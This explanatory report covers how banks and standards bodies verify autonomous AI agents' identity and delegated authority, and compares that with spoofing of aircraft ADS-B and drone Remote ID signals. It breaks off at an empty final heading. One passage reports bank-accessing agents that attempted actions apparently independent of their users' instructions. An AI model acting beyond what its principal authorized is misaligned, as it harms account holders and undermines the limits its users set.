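# Verifying the identity and authorization of autonomous AI agents in shared spaces

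## What does it mean to verify an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, with limited supervision. It can log in to websites, buy goods, run code or ask a bank to make a payment. Verifying an agent means checking which agent it is, who it acts for and what it may do. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys and runs it, and a separate company, the model provider, often hosts the AI model that the agent calls. The relying party is whoever must decide whether to trust the agent, such as a website, a bank or a police officer.

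Large American banks ran into the problem in public in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that unvetted AI agents were getting into customers' accounts. Some customers had given agents their login name and password, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Banks typically flagged and blocked the transactions that followed, but they could not class them as unauthorized, because the customer had shared the login. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though it had seen no rogue ones. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, gives the banks' reason: they have trouble telling what a customer authorized from what a rogue agent did. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the authentication standards body FIDO Alliance, told Daly that limiting or ending access is the right call as long as agents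 have no credentials that a bank can check. (A credential is a digital statement about an agent that a relying party can verify.)

### What the bank needs to know

Suppose Ana tells an agent to pay her $240 electricity bill, and her bank receives a payment request. In *‘Know your agent’*, Gordon (2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Group's enterprise arm, on what a bank must now ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" The bank also needs to know whether the answers are true, what the permission covers and, in some cases, what software the agent is running.

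Identification is stating which agent, operator or machine this is. A request might carry the agent's serial number and its operator's name. Such a statement proves little on its own. For example, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that no outsider vouches for the contents of Agent Cards, the files in which agents that use Google's A2A protocol describe themselves, so an operator can publish any card it likes.

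Authentication is proving that the stated identity is true. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as showing possession and control of something already tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. The guidelines use "subject" to mean a natural person, which Ana's agent is not.

Authorization is permission to do a particular thing within stated limits, and it is separate from identity. A bank may be quite sure which agent it is dealing with and still refuse a payment. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab set such a limit within a single week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They let authorized connectors read balances but do not let outside agents move money.

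Ana gives the agent permission by delegation, which means she passes on part of her authority. The agent may delegate in turn, for example to a second agent that fills in payment forms. Otsuka and colleagues give the rule that each delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions. If Ana allowed one payment of $240, no agent further down the chain may pay $300.

Finally, attestation is signed, hardware-backed evidence of what software a machine is running. A bank might want it because an operator could get approval for one program and then run another.

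If Ana shares her password with an agent, the bank learns only that the sender knows the password, and nothing separate about the agent, the operator, the limits or the software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that such sharing destroys accountability and that a business may struggle to tell the agent from the human. Long-lived API keys, the strings that programs send to gain access to a service, have a similar flaw because they work for anyone who obtains them. Both practices are common. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

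In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask about identification, authentication and authorization under separate headings, with delegation as part of authorization. Their project would begin with agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. It might later cover external agents from untrusted sources, which is what Ana's agent is to her bank.

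### Signatures, certificates, revocation and replay

Most ways of authenticating software depend on the digital signature, which works with a pair of matching keys.

1. The operator's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone.
2. To send the message *m*, "pay $240 to the electricity company", the software puts *m* and the private key into a signing function. The result is a string of digits, the signature *s*.
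3. The bank puts *m*, *s* and the public key into a checking function. The answer is yes only if *s* came from the matching private key and nobody has altered *m*. If someone changes $240 to $2,400 on the way, the check fails.

In symbols, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and the bank accepts if Check(public key, *m*, *s*) = yes. The scheme depends on nobody being able to feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The bank can then check signatures without being able to produce them. According to NIST, signatures protect the origin and integrity of a message and support non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot easily deny the message afterwards. Signatures do not keep the message secret or stop anyone from sending it twice.

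The bank still has to find out whose public key it holds, because an impostor can generate a pair of keys and attach an honest operator's name to the public one. It can find out from a certificate, which is a short signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular operator until a given date. An issuer that the bank already trusts checks who the operator is and signs the certificate. The bank verifies the signature with the issuer's own public key, which it already has, perhaps built into its software. One issuer can vouch for thousands of operators that the bank has never dealt with.

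Verification that relies on a certificate depends on how carefully the issuer checked the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. The paper cites evidence that TRUSTe-certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

A certificate is also reliable only if its holder alone controls the private key. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures pass every check. The remedy is to revoke the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. The operator reports the theft, the issuer marks the certificate as cancelled, and the bank checks the issuer's list, or asks the issuer directly, before it accepts a signature. Revocation works only once somebody has noticed the theft and the bank has learned of the cancellation. Otsuka and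 colleagues observe that services which accept an agent's token (a temporary digital pass) typically have no direct channel back to whoever issued it. Issuers can shorten the life of their credentials so that a stolen one soon expires. They can also send out warnings themselves, for instance through the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which the OpenID Foundation has standardised for this purpose.

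An attacker can replay a signed message without stealing the key. If someone records Ana's genuine payment order and sends it again the next day, the signature is still valid, and a bank that doesn't check for repeats pays the bill twice. NIST's *replay attack* entry describes capturing authentication information and retransmitting it later to gain an unauthorized effect. The usual defence is a nonce, which one of the definitions NIST collects describes as a value that never repeats with the same key. The bank issues a fresh random number, the agent's software includes it in the message it signs, and the bank rejects any order whose number it has already seen.

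A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, whereas a proof-of-possession token also requires a fresh signature over the details of each request, made with a private key. A thief who has the second kind of token but not the key cannot use it.

### Four levels of identity

A signature ties a message to a key, but somebody still has to decide what the key stands for, since "the agent" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels, which they call model, agent, workload and delegated identity, and argue that confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

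| Level | What it names | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model: its weights (the numbers it learned), its architecture and its training history | A model card (a published description) or a digital fingerprint of the weights | Until retraining |
| Configured agent | A model set up for a job, with instructions, a persona and tools | An agent card or a fingerprint of the instructions | A session or a task |
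| Running instance | One process on one machine at one moment | A short-lived certificate for that process | Briefly |
| Delegated authority | What a principal has allowed | A token that traces the permission back to the principal | As long as the grant |

Suppose Ana's bank had evidence at only one level. A fingerprint of the weights would show that the agent runs on a well-known model, but a fraudster's agent may run on the same one. Evidence about the configuration would help more, though Otsuka and colleagues place most identity weaknesses at this level, because someone can tamper with an agent's instructions or steal its credentials without touching the model. A certificate for the running instance identifies one process among possibly thousands with the same configuration, but in Otsuka and colleagues' phrase it covers the container and not the content. For a payment, the bank most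 needs evidence of delegated authority. This is not quite a level like the others, because a model, a configured agent or a running process can each carry a grant from a principal.

The boundaries of an agent are not settled. Chan and colleagues define an agent instance as a model and its supporting software set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. An instance may not correspond to one process on one machine, because a provider may handle requests from several instances together on the same hardware. An identifier for Ana's instance and a certificate for the process that serves her could therefore refer to different things. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) describes the same difficulty on networks, where several agents may share a device and one agent may use several devices and connections at once. It treats what counts as an agent's identity there as an open question.

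*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity record that covers several levels instead of choosing one. The record lists the agent instance, the operator, the human or process that authorized the agent, the available tools, the scope of the delegation, the period of validity and the evidence an investigator would need to reconstruct the agent's actions. It contains most of what Ana's bank wants to know, provided that someone the bank trusts vouches for it.

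### Why agents are harder to identify than people

A bank recognises a customer by something she is (a fingerprint), has (a phone) or knows (a password). Each of these is tied to a single body that lasts and that nobody can duplicate, but software has no such body.

Anyone with access to an agent's files can copy them exactly, including the keys, and no cryptographic test can distinguish the copies. Security questions like those banks ask callers do not help either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, and that copying the memory does not copy the authority. Which copy may continue as the agent depends on who authorized it, and a bank cannot learn that by questioning the copies.

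Operators can also run the same agent many times over. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. That figure covers machine identities in general, so it is a better guide to how many identities companies have to track than to how many agents they run.

An operator can also replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or connect a new tool between one payment and the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* stresses that what an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its model, so an earlier check may no longer describe the agent accurately. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and governance, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls after such changes, with more effort where the risk is greater. A bank also cannot rely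 on an agent's habits, as it does when it spots unusual spending on a card, because the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions.

Some agents exist only for a single call, which is shorter than an ordinary login session, so anyone investigating them later has only the logs to examine.

Chan and colleagues note that agents are not legal entities. A bank can sue an agent's user or the company that runs the agent, but not the agent. Somebody therefore has to link the agent to a person or company. Chan and colleagues call this step identity binding and compare it to the licence plate on a car. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when the law or a dispute requires it.

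There is disagreement over how much new machinery this requires. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending identity systems made for humans won't work, and that designers must start from first principles. NIST regards the problems as old ones (shared passwords, permanent keys, excessive permissions) and wants to build on existing standards. NIST's position is stronger where one organisation runs both the agents and the systems they use. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE, a framework for issuing short-lived identities to running software, as ready for production, and report that the payments company Block has deployed it. Ana's bank is in a harder position because it enrolled neither the agent nor the operator. NIST concedes that, for consumers' agents, work on credentials tied to the user's identity is still at an early stage.

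### Five cases that a check may face

- A forged identity: the agent claims a name that belongs to someone else or to nobody.
- A stolen credential: the credential is real, but the party using it is not its holder.
- A copy of a genuine agent: the same software, perhaps with the same keys, runs where its operator did not intend.
- A genuine agent that someone else has taken over: it follows an outsider's instructions while its credentials stay valid.
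- An agent that declares nothing: to the relying party it looks like an ordinary customer.

Signatures and certificates work well against forgery, and revocation works against theft once somebody has noticed it. These measures do much less against a copy that holds the keys or against a takeover, because the signatures are still valid. An agent that declares nothing, such as one that logs in with a customer's password, gives the bank no credential of its own to examine. Such an agent is not necessarily an impostor, meaning an agent whose apparent identity or authority is false, since it may be paying exactly the bill that Ana asked it to pay.

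An agent can also go wrong when its identity is genuine. According to Dunya News, some of the agents in the Axios report had tried to take actions that appeared to be independent of their users' instructions. Perfect identity checks would have let the banks know whom to call but would not have stopped those actions by themselves, though strict limits on authorization might have.

### Registered machines and unregistered software

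Official registries already exist for some other machines. Aircraft carry registration marks, many countries register drones or the people who fly them, and some authorities license autonomous vehicles before allowing them on public roads. Licensing for software agents is still mostly a proposal. Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers but leave open whether a registry of agents should exist.

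Gordon reports that in September 2026 Ant International, the payments arm of Ant Group, announced work with Mastercard and Visa on a framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still gathering comments on its own project, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), and plans to produce practical guidance for organisations, not a licence for agents.

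## What has the spoofing of aircraft signals taught?

Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, but most airliners also broadcast their identity and position by radio. They use a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the messages. Standard messages carry no proof of their origin, so spoofing, or sending false identity or position data that receivers accept as real, has been possible from the start. The aviation industry has had more than a decade to learn how much that matters.

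### What an aircraft broadcasts

Ho, in *ADS-B spoofing and mitigating measures*, describes how a position gets from the sky to a controller's screen. Ho works for Singapore's civil aviation authority and gave the talk in New Delhi in April 2025, at a symposium on interference with satellite navigation whose proceedings ICAO (2025) published. (ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the United Nations agency for aviation.)

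1. The aircraft's equipment calculates its position from the signals of GPS or similar satellites.
2. The transponder, a radio unit on board, puts the position, altitude, velocity and flight identity into short messages and broadcasts them.
3. Ground receivers collect the messages and pass them to the air traffic control system, which shows the aircraft on the screen.

Each message also contains a 24-bit address, which the country of registration assigns from its own block. The call sign is less permanent, since the crew types it in. According to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), aircraft send position and velocity twice a second and their identification every five seconds. The messages contain check digits that reveal transmission errors, but anyone can compute those, so unlike a digital signature, they don't prove who sent the message.

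Controllers use ADS-B to keep aircraft apart, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected it to be more precise than radar. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) made the broadcasts compulsory from 1 January 2020 at high altitudes, around busy airports and in some other airspace. The European Union followed in December 2020 for larger and faster aircraft. Pilots with the right equipment can see other aircraft's broadcasts in the cockpit, although the American rule doesn't require that equipment. The US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* describes drones that detect other aircraft using ADS-B messages together with a camera. Hobbyists feed the broadcasts they receive to public tracking websites.

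### The laboratory demonstrations

In 2012 Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon, then at the French research school EURECOM, presented a laboratory demonstration at the Black Hat security conference. They sent messages about an invented aircraft to their own receiver, which displayed it like a real one. Air traffic specialists disputed how hard such an attack would be outside a laboratory. Matthias Schäfer, Vincent Lenders and Ivan Martinovic investigated this in 2013 with controlled experiments. They found that attacks could be cheap and effective, and concluded that no safety-critical decision should rely on ADS-B alone.

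Traditional radar finds an aircraft whether or not it cooperates, while Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) depends on what the aircraft reports about itself. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic, 2013) distinguishes defences that prove who sent a message from those that verify the position it contains. Aviation has made far more progress on verifying positions than on proving who sent a message.

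None of these experiments deceived a working controller or pilot. The receivers had no radar picture or flight plans to compare with the false messages. But *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* concludes that, at the level of the radio link, a receiver cannot tell invented aircraft from real ones.

### The false presidential aircraft

On 28 January 2026, ADS-B Exchange, a public site that combines data from volunteers' receivers, showed a track under the identity of a Boeing VC-25A, the type that normally serves as Air Force One. The track had the call sign VANCE1 and drew a meme of the US vice president, JD Vance, across the map. Fan (2026), in *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*, reported that no such flight was taking place.

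Early headlines spoke of spoofed signals. If somebody really had broadcast false messages, pilots and controllers in southern Florida could have received them. If somebody had uploaded false data to the website, only its visitors would have seen the aircraft. The best public evidence comes from a Hacker News discussion that wubin opened under the title *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, and it points to an upload:

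- The track was missing from several other tracking sites, including Flightradar24 and adsb.lol. A real broadcast should have reached receivers that feed those sites as well.
- The area has many receivers, so more than one of them should have picked up a radio signal.
- ADS-B Exchange labelled the source of the data "Other".

Commenters also noticed that the supposed jumbo jet was flying at 80 knots at 50,000 feet, which shows that the data were false but not how they got in. People who could not see the site's logs inferred that the data were uploaded. Their absence from so many other sites is hard to explain any other way, and Fan's account agrees. Calling the incident an attack on aviation would be misleading.

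The authorities have to find the transmitter to stop a false broadcast, whereas the website has to check its contributors to stop a false upload. One commenter suggested flagging any odd track that only one receiver reports in a densely covered area. Location checks on a single contributor are weaker, because volunteers often enter the wrong coordinates for their own receivers. Fan mentions newer tracking networks that use more secure hardware to reduce false feeds. Such hardware can show which receiver supplied the data, but the data may still be wrong. When a second image appeared about a day later, ADS-B Exchange blocked access to the history of the addresses involved.

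### False signals in real operations

On 1 March 2025, pilots near Washington's Reagan National Airport received false warnings from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft directly, without depending on ADS-B positions, and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems close. Like ADS-B messages, its messages lack authentication. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reports ten instructions to climb or descend and three abandoned landings. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the warnings continued for more than three hours. Crews looked for the other aircraft and saw nothing, and the control tower knew of no traffic there.

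According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had switched on nearby, outside the agreed limits and without notice. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head later confirmed to a Senate hearing that counter-drone testing by the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the alerts. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Longo and colleagues argue that the data fit a deliberate attack. The FAA's explanation has better support because it rests on spectrum measurements and a named system, whereas the pattern of alerts alone cannot establish intent.

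Longo and colleagues also showed how investigators could have found the source. Aircraft that receive a collision-avoidance instruction broadcast details of the supposed threat, and tracking sites had stored those broadcasts. Data from two encounters narrowed the source's likely location to about 4.3 square kilometres.

A more widespread problem is counterfeit satellite signals, which may cause a genuine aircraft to calculate and broadcast a wrong position. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) describes aircraft that seemed to fly in circles around Smolensk in Russia, and others over the Black Sea that seemed to be approaching airports in Crimea. Aireon's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) calls the rise in such incidents over the previous two years unprecedented. Aireon sells satellite-based aircraft surveillance, so it has an interest in the problem, but the Smolensk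 and Black Sea tracks are independent evidence that the problem exists.

### Checking a claimed position

Controllers can compare an ADS-B track with primary radar, which sends out a pulse and detects the echo. An invented aircraft produces no echo. Controllers can also look for a matching flight plan or ask the pilot to respond.

Receivers can check a position without radar by comparing when a message reached each of them. Radio covers about 300 metres per microsecond (µs, a millionth of a second). If *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the distances from the claimed position to receivers A and B, the message should reach B later than A by

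(*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) / 300 µs, with distances in metres.

Suppose an aircraft claims a position 12 km east of receiver A, 18 km west of receiver B and 24 km south of receiver C. If we ignore height, its message should take 40 µs to reach A, 60 µs to reach B and 80 µs to reach C. We can check the claim without knowing when the message was sent, because B should receive it 20 µs after A, and C 40 µs after A.

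Suppose the message instead came from a transmitter beside B. Receivers A and C are each 30 km from B, so both get the message 100 µs after B does. A message from the claimed position would have reached B 20 µs after A, but this one reached B 100 µs before A. The 120 µs difference corresponds to 36 km, so the claimed position fails the check.

Multilateration uses the same gaps in arrival time to locate the transmitter. The gap between two receivers places it somewhere on a curve. A third receiver adds another curve, and the transmitter lies where they cross. Finding its height as well generally takes a fourth receiver. The method also helps when an aircraft's satellite navigation has been spoofed, because it doesn't rely on the position the aircraft broadcasts.

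The method's accuracy depends on the receivers' clocks. Ho calculates that a timing error of 0.05 µs shifts the result by 15 metres. Receivers from different manufacturers may timestamp the same message up to 40 µs apart, which is an error of 12 km. Correction can reduce that to 10 µs, or 3 km. A network with that error would still expose the transmitter beside B, but it could miss a false position a kilometre or two from the true one.

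Ho goes through the points at which false data can enter and what controllers should do in each case. Four of them show how much the response varies:

| Where false data enter | Who is affected | What controllers see | How they carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signals reaching aircraft | Aircraft in one area | Tracks that differ from radar or disappear | Use other surveillance in that area |
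| One aircraft's transponder | Usually that aircraft alone | The same wrong track at every control centre | Treat the aircraft as having no ADS-B |
| Radio messages reaching ground receivers | Receivers within range | Extra or duplicate aircraft | Disconnect those receivers |
| The line from a receiver to the control centre | Whatever that line feeds | False aircraft or wrong positions | Disconnect the line and use another network |

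Ana's bank has no equivalent of multilateration, which works because an aircraft has a physical location and its signals take time to travel. The bank would learn little about whom a software agent acts for from locating the server that runs it.

### Real aircraft with false names, or none

Checking an aircraft's position cannot confirm its identity. On 3 November 2026 a business jet flew from Rome to Tehran and stayed about eight hours. Cenciotti (2026), in *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran*, reports that its 24-bit address came from Italy's block and that its call sign resembled an Italian registration. Searches of public databases linked neither to any known aircraft. Radar would have confirmed that a jet was there, but only the records gave observers a reason to doubt its identity, and public records are incomplete.

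The flight may well have been authorized. ItaMilRadar, the tracking site that first reported it, suggested that Italy's intelligence services might have operated the jet. The site had also tracked an earlier Italian flight that brought the journalist Cecilia Sala home from Tehran (ItaMilRadar, 2025). It could neither confirm nor rule out that flight's address, and the flight plan listed Naples as the destination although the aircraft landed in Rome. A state can authorize a flight and still give outsiders misleading information about it.

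Authorized aircraft also go silent. Since 2019 US rules have let government aircraft on sensitive missions stop broadcasting. One reason is military secrecy. Defense Daily's *GAO Report* describes auditors' concern that ADS-B did not fully protect information about military operations from adversaries. On 8 July 2026 President Trump secretly left Turkey on a smaller military jet because of a reported Iranian threat. Fortune's *Trump secretly swapped planes from Air Force One to small jet* (2026) says he changed aircraft by way of a catering truck. *Purported Iranian Threat Sparked Air Force One Subterfuge* (Folks, 2026) says the smaller jet reportedly flew with its transponder and ADS-B off, while the usual presidential aircraft flew without him under the call sign Air Force One. An observer who assumed that silent aircraft were impostors would have suspected the one carrying the president.

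### Why the messages are still unsigned

Digital signatures would let receivers reject most fake aircraft, and engineers have specified signed broadcasts for drones. Three obstacles have kept signatures out of standard ADS-B.

An ordinary ADS-B message has 112 bits, of which 56 carry the content. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, so signing one position report would need ten more messages of the same size. At two reports a second, each aircraft would send 20 extra messages a second on an already crowded frequency.

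Keys would have to work across borders. A receiver in Singapore would need to accept certificates for aircraft registered in Brazil or Norway, and to get prompt notice when an issuer revoked one. Countries would have to agree on who issues the certificates and what happens to an aircraft whose certificate expires in flight.

The third obstacle is the equipment already installed. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and new avionics need safety approval. During the long changeover, receivers would have to keep accepting unsigned messages, so an impostor could leave the signature out.

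*Secure Authentication of ADS-B Aircraft Communications using Retroactive Key Publication* (2019) proposes that aircraft add a code made with a secret key to their messages and publish the key a little later. Receivers store each message and check its code once they have the key. By then the key has expired, so nobody can use it to forge a new message that receivers will accept. The scheme needs no two-way connection and tolerates lost messages, but receivers can't check a message immediately, and they still need a trusted way to connect the first key to a particular aircraft.

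Officials have shown interest in stronger protection. *HAVE CRYPTO* (Burfeind, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) describes a limited trial of secured ADS-B that US military testers flew in September 2019. In a working paper published by ICAO (2025), a group of Latin American and Caribbean states asked for data integrity controls such as hashing and HMAC, and for surveillance that combines several kinds of sensor. A plain hash (a short fingerprint of a message) would not prove origin, because a forger can compute one too. HMAC adds a secret key, but any receiver that can check the code could also produce it, which is a problem for a broadcast meant for everyone.

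Even perfect signatures would not have prevented some of the false tracks. The aircraft that seemed to circle Smolensk would have signed their wrong positions. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter described a faulty FAA system that broadcast false targets around New York, rotated 13 degrees from the real aircraft. Those messages would have carried a valid FAA signature.

The argument for tolerating unsigned messages is that controllers have other ways to track aircraft. A disruption near Dallas in 2022 gives this some support. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* attributes it to spoofed satellite signals, which confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead.

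The argument depends on the other layers, and they cost money. Countries adopted ADS-B partly because it would be cheaper than radar, but each radar they retire to save money also removes a check. Monitoring has gaps too. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had no defined real-time capability to detect all threats to the radio spectrum, which officials blamed on budget constraints. The FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

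Layers also help only people who have access to them and time to use them. A controller can compare a suspicious track with radar and call the pilot. A pilot who gets a collision-avoidance instruction has to obey at once, and a person watching a public map has neither the radar picture nor the flight plan.

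## Does Remote ID show who is flying a drone?

Remote ID can lead to a drone's owner, but the owner may not be the person flying it, and the ID may be false. It is a short message, broadcast over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, that identifies the drone and gives its position. The FAA likens it to a digital licence plate. Drones in the United States broadcast it instead of ADS-B, which most of them are not allowed to use. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) explains that so many extra ADS-B transmitters could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on.

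### What the American rule requires

The rule is Part 89 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Pilots had to comply from 16 September 2023, although the FAA announced that it might not penalise violations in the first six months. The current text is in *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule covers every drone that its owner has registered or must register, and foreign drones flown in the United States. According to the FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021), a drone of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less needs Remote ID only if the pilot flies under rules that require registration, such as Part 107, which covers most commercial flights.

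A pilot can comply in one of three ways:

- Fly a drone with built-in Remote ID.
- Attach a broadcast module to an older or home-built drone, and keep the drone in sight.
- Fly without Remote ID, but in sight and inside an area that the FAA has set aside for this. Only recognised flying clubs and educational institutions can apply for such an area.

Built-in equipment broadcasts an identifier, the drone's position, altitude and velocity, the position and altitude of the control station, the time and an emergency status. Under the eCFR's *§ 89.315 Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*, a module sends less. It gives the take-off point instead of the control station's location, so if the pilot walks 200 metres after take-off, the module still broadcasts the place where the flight began. Both must broadcast from take-off to shutdown, and if the broadcast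 fails, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

### From a serial number to a person

Suppose a police officer outside a stadium sees a drone overhead and receives its Remote ID message on a phone. Getting from that message to a name takes four steps.

1. The manufacturer gives the drone a serial number and declares to the FAA that the model meets the rule.
2. The owner enters the serial number when registering the drone.
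3. The drone broadcasts the number, and the officer's phone displays it.
4. Someone with access to the FAA's register looks up the number and finds the owner.

Members of the public can read the broadcast, but only authorised officials may match it to a name. For drones registered under the simpler scheme for small aircraft, the public part of the register shows only the owner's country, state, city and postcode and the number of drones registered. The FAA may release a name to someone who supplies a registration number, but drones do not broadcast that number.

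The owner may have lent the drone to a friend or sold it without updating the register. The FAA therefore expects police to walk to the control station and talk to whoever is there. The broadcast position is more useful than the identifier for finding the pilot.

The message also contains nothing about authorization. A drone over the stadium would broadcast the same information with or without the FAA's permission to film the match. The officer has to check the FAA's separate records of permissions and waivers as well.

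### Europe and Japan

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires a drone to broadcast its serial number and the registration number of its operator, the person or organisation responsible for it. The drone also sends the pilot's position, or the take-off point if the pilot's position is unavailable. Since January 2024 the requirement has applied to most drones with a European class label and to riskier flights in what the EU calls the specific category. If a delivery company runs 300 drones, they all broadcast the same operator number, whereas an American official has to look up each drone separately.

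Japan requires authentication, and the transport ministry's *Requirements for remote ID devices and applications* (MLIT, 2021) describes how it works. When an owner registers a drone, the government's registration system issues a secret key, and a phone app writes the key into the drone's Remote ID equipment. At least once a second, the equipment combines the key with the message and the time to produce a 12-byte code, which it sends with the message. If someone without the key alters the message, the code will no longer match it.

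Japan's method suits a government that wants to verify drones itself, but bystanders still can't check the code because, as with HMAC, checking it requires the secret key.

| | US, built-in | US, module | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number | Operator's number and drone's serial number | Registration ID and serial number |
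| Where the pilot is | Control station | Take-off point | Pilot's position or take-off point | Not required |
| Proof of origin | Not required | Not required | Not required | Code made with a secret key |

### Could the police use it?

Nearly nine months after the American deadline, GAO's *Drones* (2024) reported that the tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. One local agency thought the system could help but did not know how to use it. Officials at a large metropolitan department had expected direct access to drone owners' details but found they had none. GAO interviewed only 23 police and drone industry groups and warns against generalising from them. However, the groups included the police departments of New York, Houston and Philadelphia, which are more likely than most to have heard of the system.

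An officer who picked up a drone's serial number had to send it to one of the FAA's law enforcement assistance agents. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents nationwide, and they also worked on drug smuggling by air. They typically answered within 48 hours. Most small drones can fly for less than an hour, so the answer would come long after the flight. All seven police agencies GAO asked said the wait would significantly delay their response. The FAA was giving about 6,000 inspectors and technicians access to the register, but that would not have produced answers in real time either.

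Only a receiver near the drone can pick up its Remote ID broadcast. The FAA first proposed that drones also send their data over the internet, where distant officials could have read it, but dropped the idea after objections about cybersecurity and other difficulties. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was developing an app for police, told GAO that the app would bring its full benefits only with an extensive network of sensors to receive the signals, but planning for such a network had barely begun.

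GAO made four recommendations. The status page for GAO's *Drones* (2024) lists two as implemented and two as open:

- **Help for police (implemented).** The FAA showed GAO the slides from a conference in March 2026 at which it had demonstrated an app for looking up registration data. This is evidence that training has started, but it says little about how many officers can use the app.
- **An interface to the register (implemented).** The FAA built DiSCVR, through which authorised users can retrieve a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorization. DHS agencies may use it. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, opted out and has no direct access.
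- **The DHS app (open).** DHS had expected to finish by 31 August 2025. GAO asked for news in January 2026 and was still waiting for a reply when it last updated the page.
- **Location data over a network (open).** In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's line of sight would settle how to provide them.

The DiSCVR interface is the biggest improvement because it can replace a two-day wait with a direct query and covers authorization as well as identity. It helps only officers whose agency has access and who have already received a message.

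In *Transforming Aviation*, published in February 2026, GAO examined whether drones and crewed aircraft can avoid each other. FAA officials said they had not designed Remote ID to let crewed aircraft detect drones. A researcher who had studied the idea told GAO that beacon range varies greatly. Among beacons that meet FAA standards, one may reach far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, while another reaches only a fraction of that distance. The officer's phone may therefore receive no signal from a drone simply because its beacon is weak. The FAA's August 2025 proposal would require both Remote ID and collision-avoidance technology on drone flights beyond line of sight. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and milestones for getting drones to communicate with other aircraft, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

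### Messages without proof

The American rule doesn't require a drone to prove that its message is genuine. Veara, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *TBRD* that a receiver therefore can't tell a real drone's message from a false one. A drone broadcasts its serial number to everyone in range, so knowing the number isn't evidence that a sender is that drone.

Veara and colleagues cite several public demonstrations of false Remote ID broadcasts. These show that receivers do not verify who sent a message, but not that anyone has fooled a police force this way. Because the register would link a false message to a real owner, investigators who treated the broadcast as proof could accuse a registered pilot of a flight that never took place. They would need other evidence of the flight, such as a sighting, a radar track or the drone's own flight log.

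The FAA's original proposal included cybersecurity protections for Remote ID data. According to GAO, the FAA removed them when it dropped the internet connection from the proposal. The industry's technical standard, F3411, reserves space for authentication data. But IETF's *DRIP Auth Formats* (2024), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, notes that F3411 defines only the frame for these data and no method for producing them.

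### Revealing each key later

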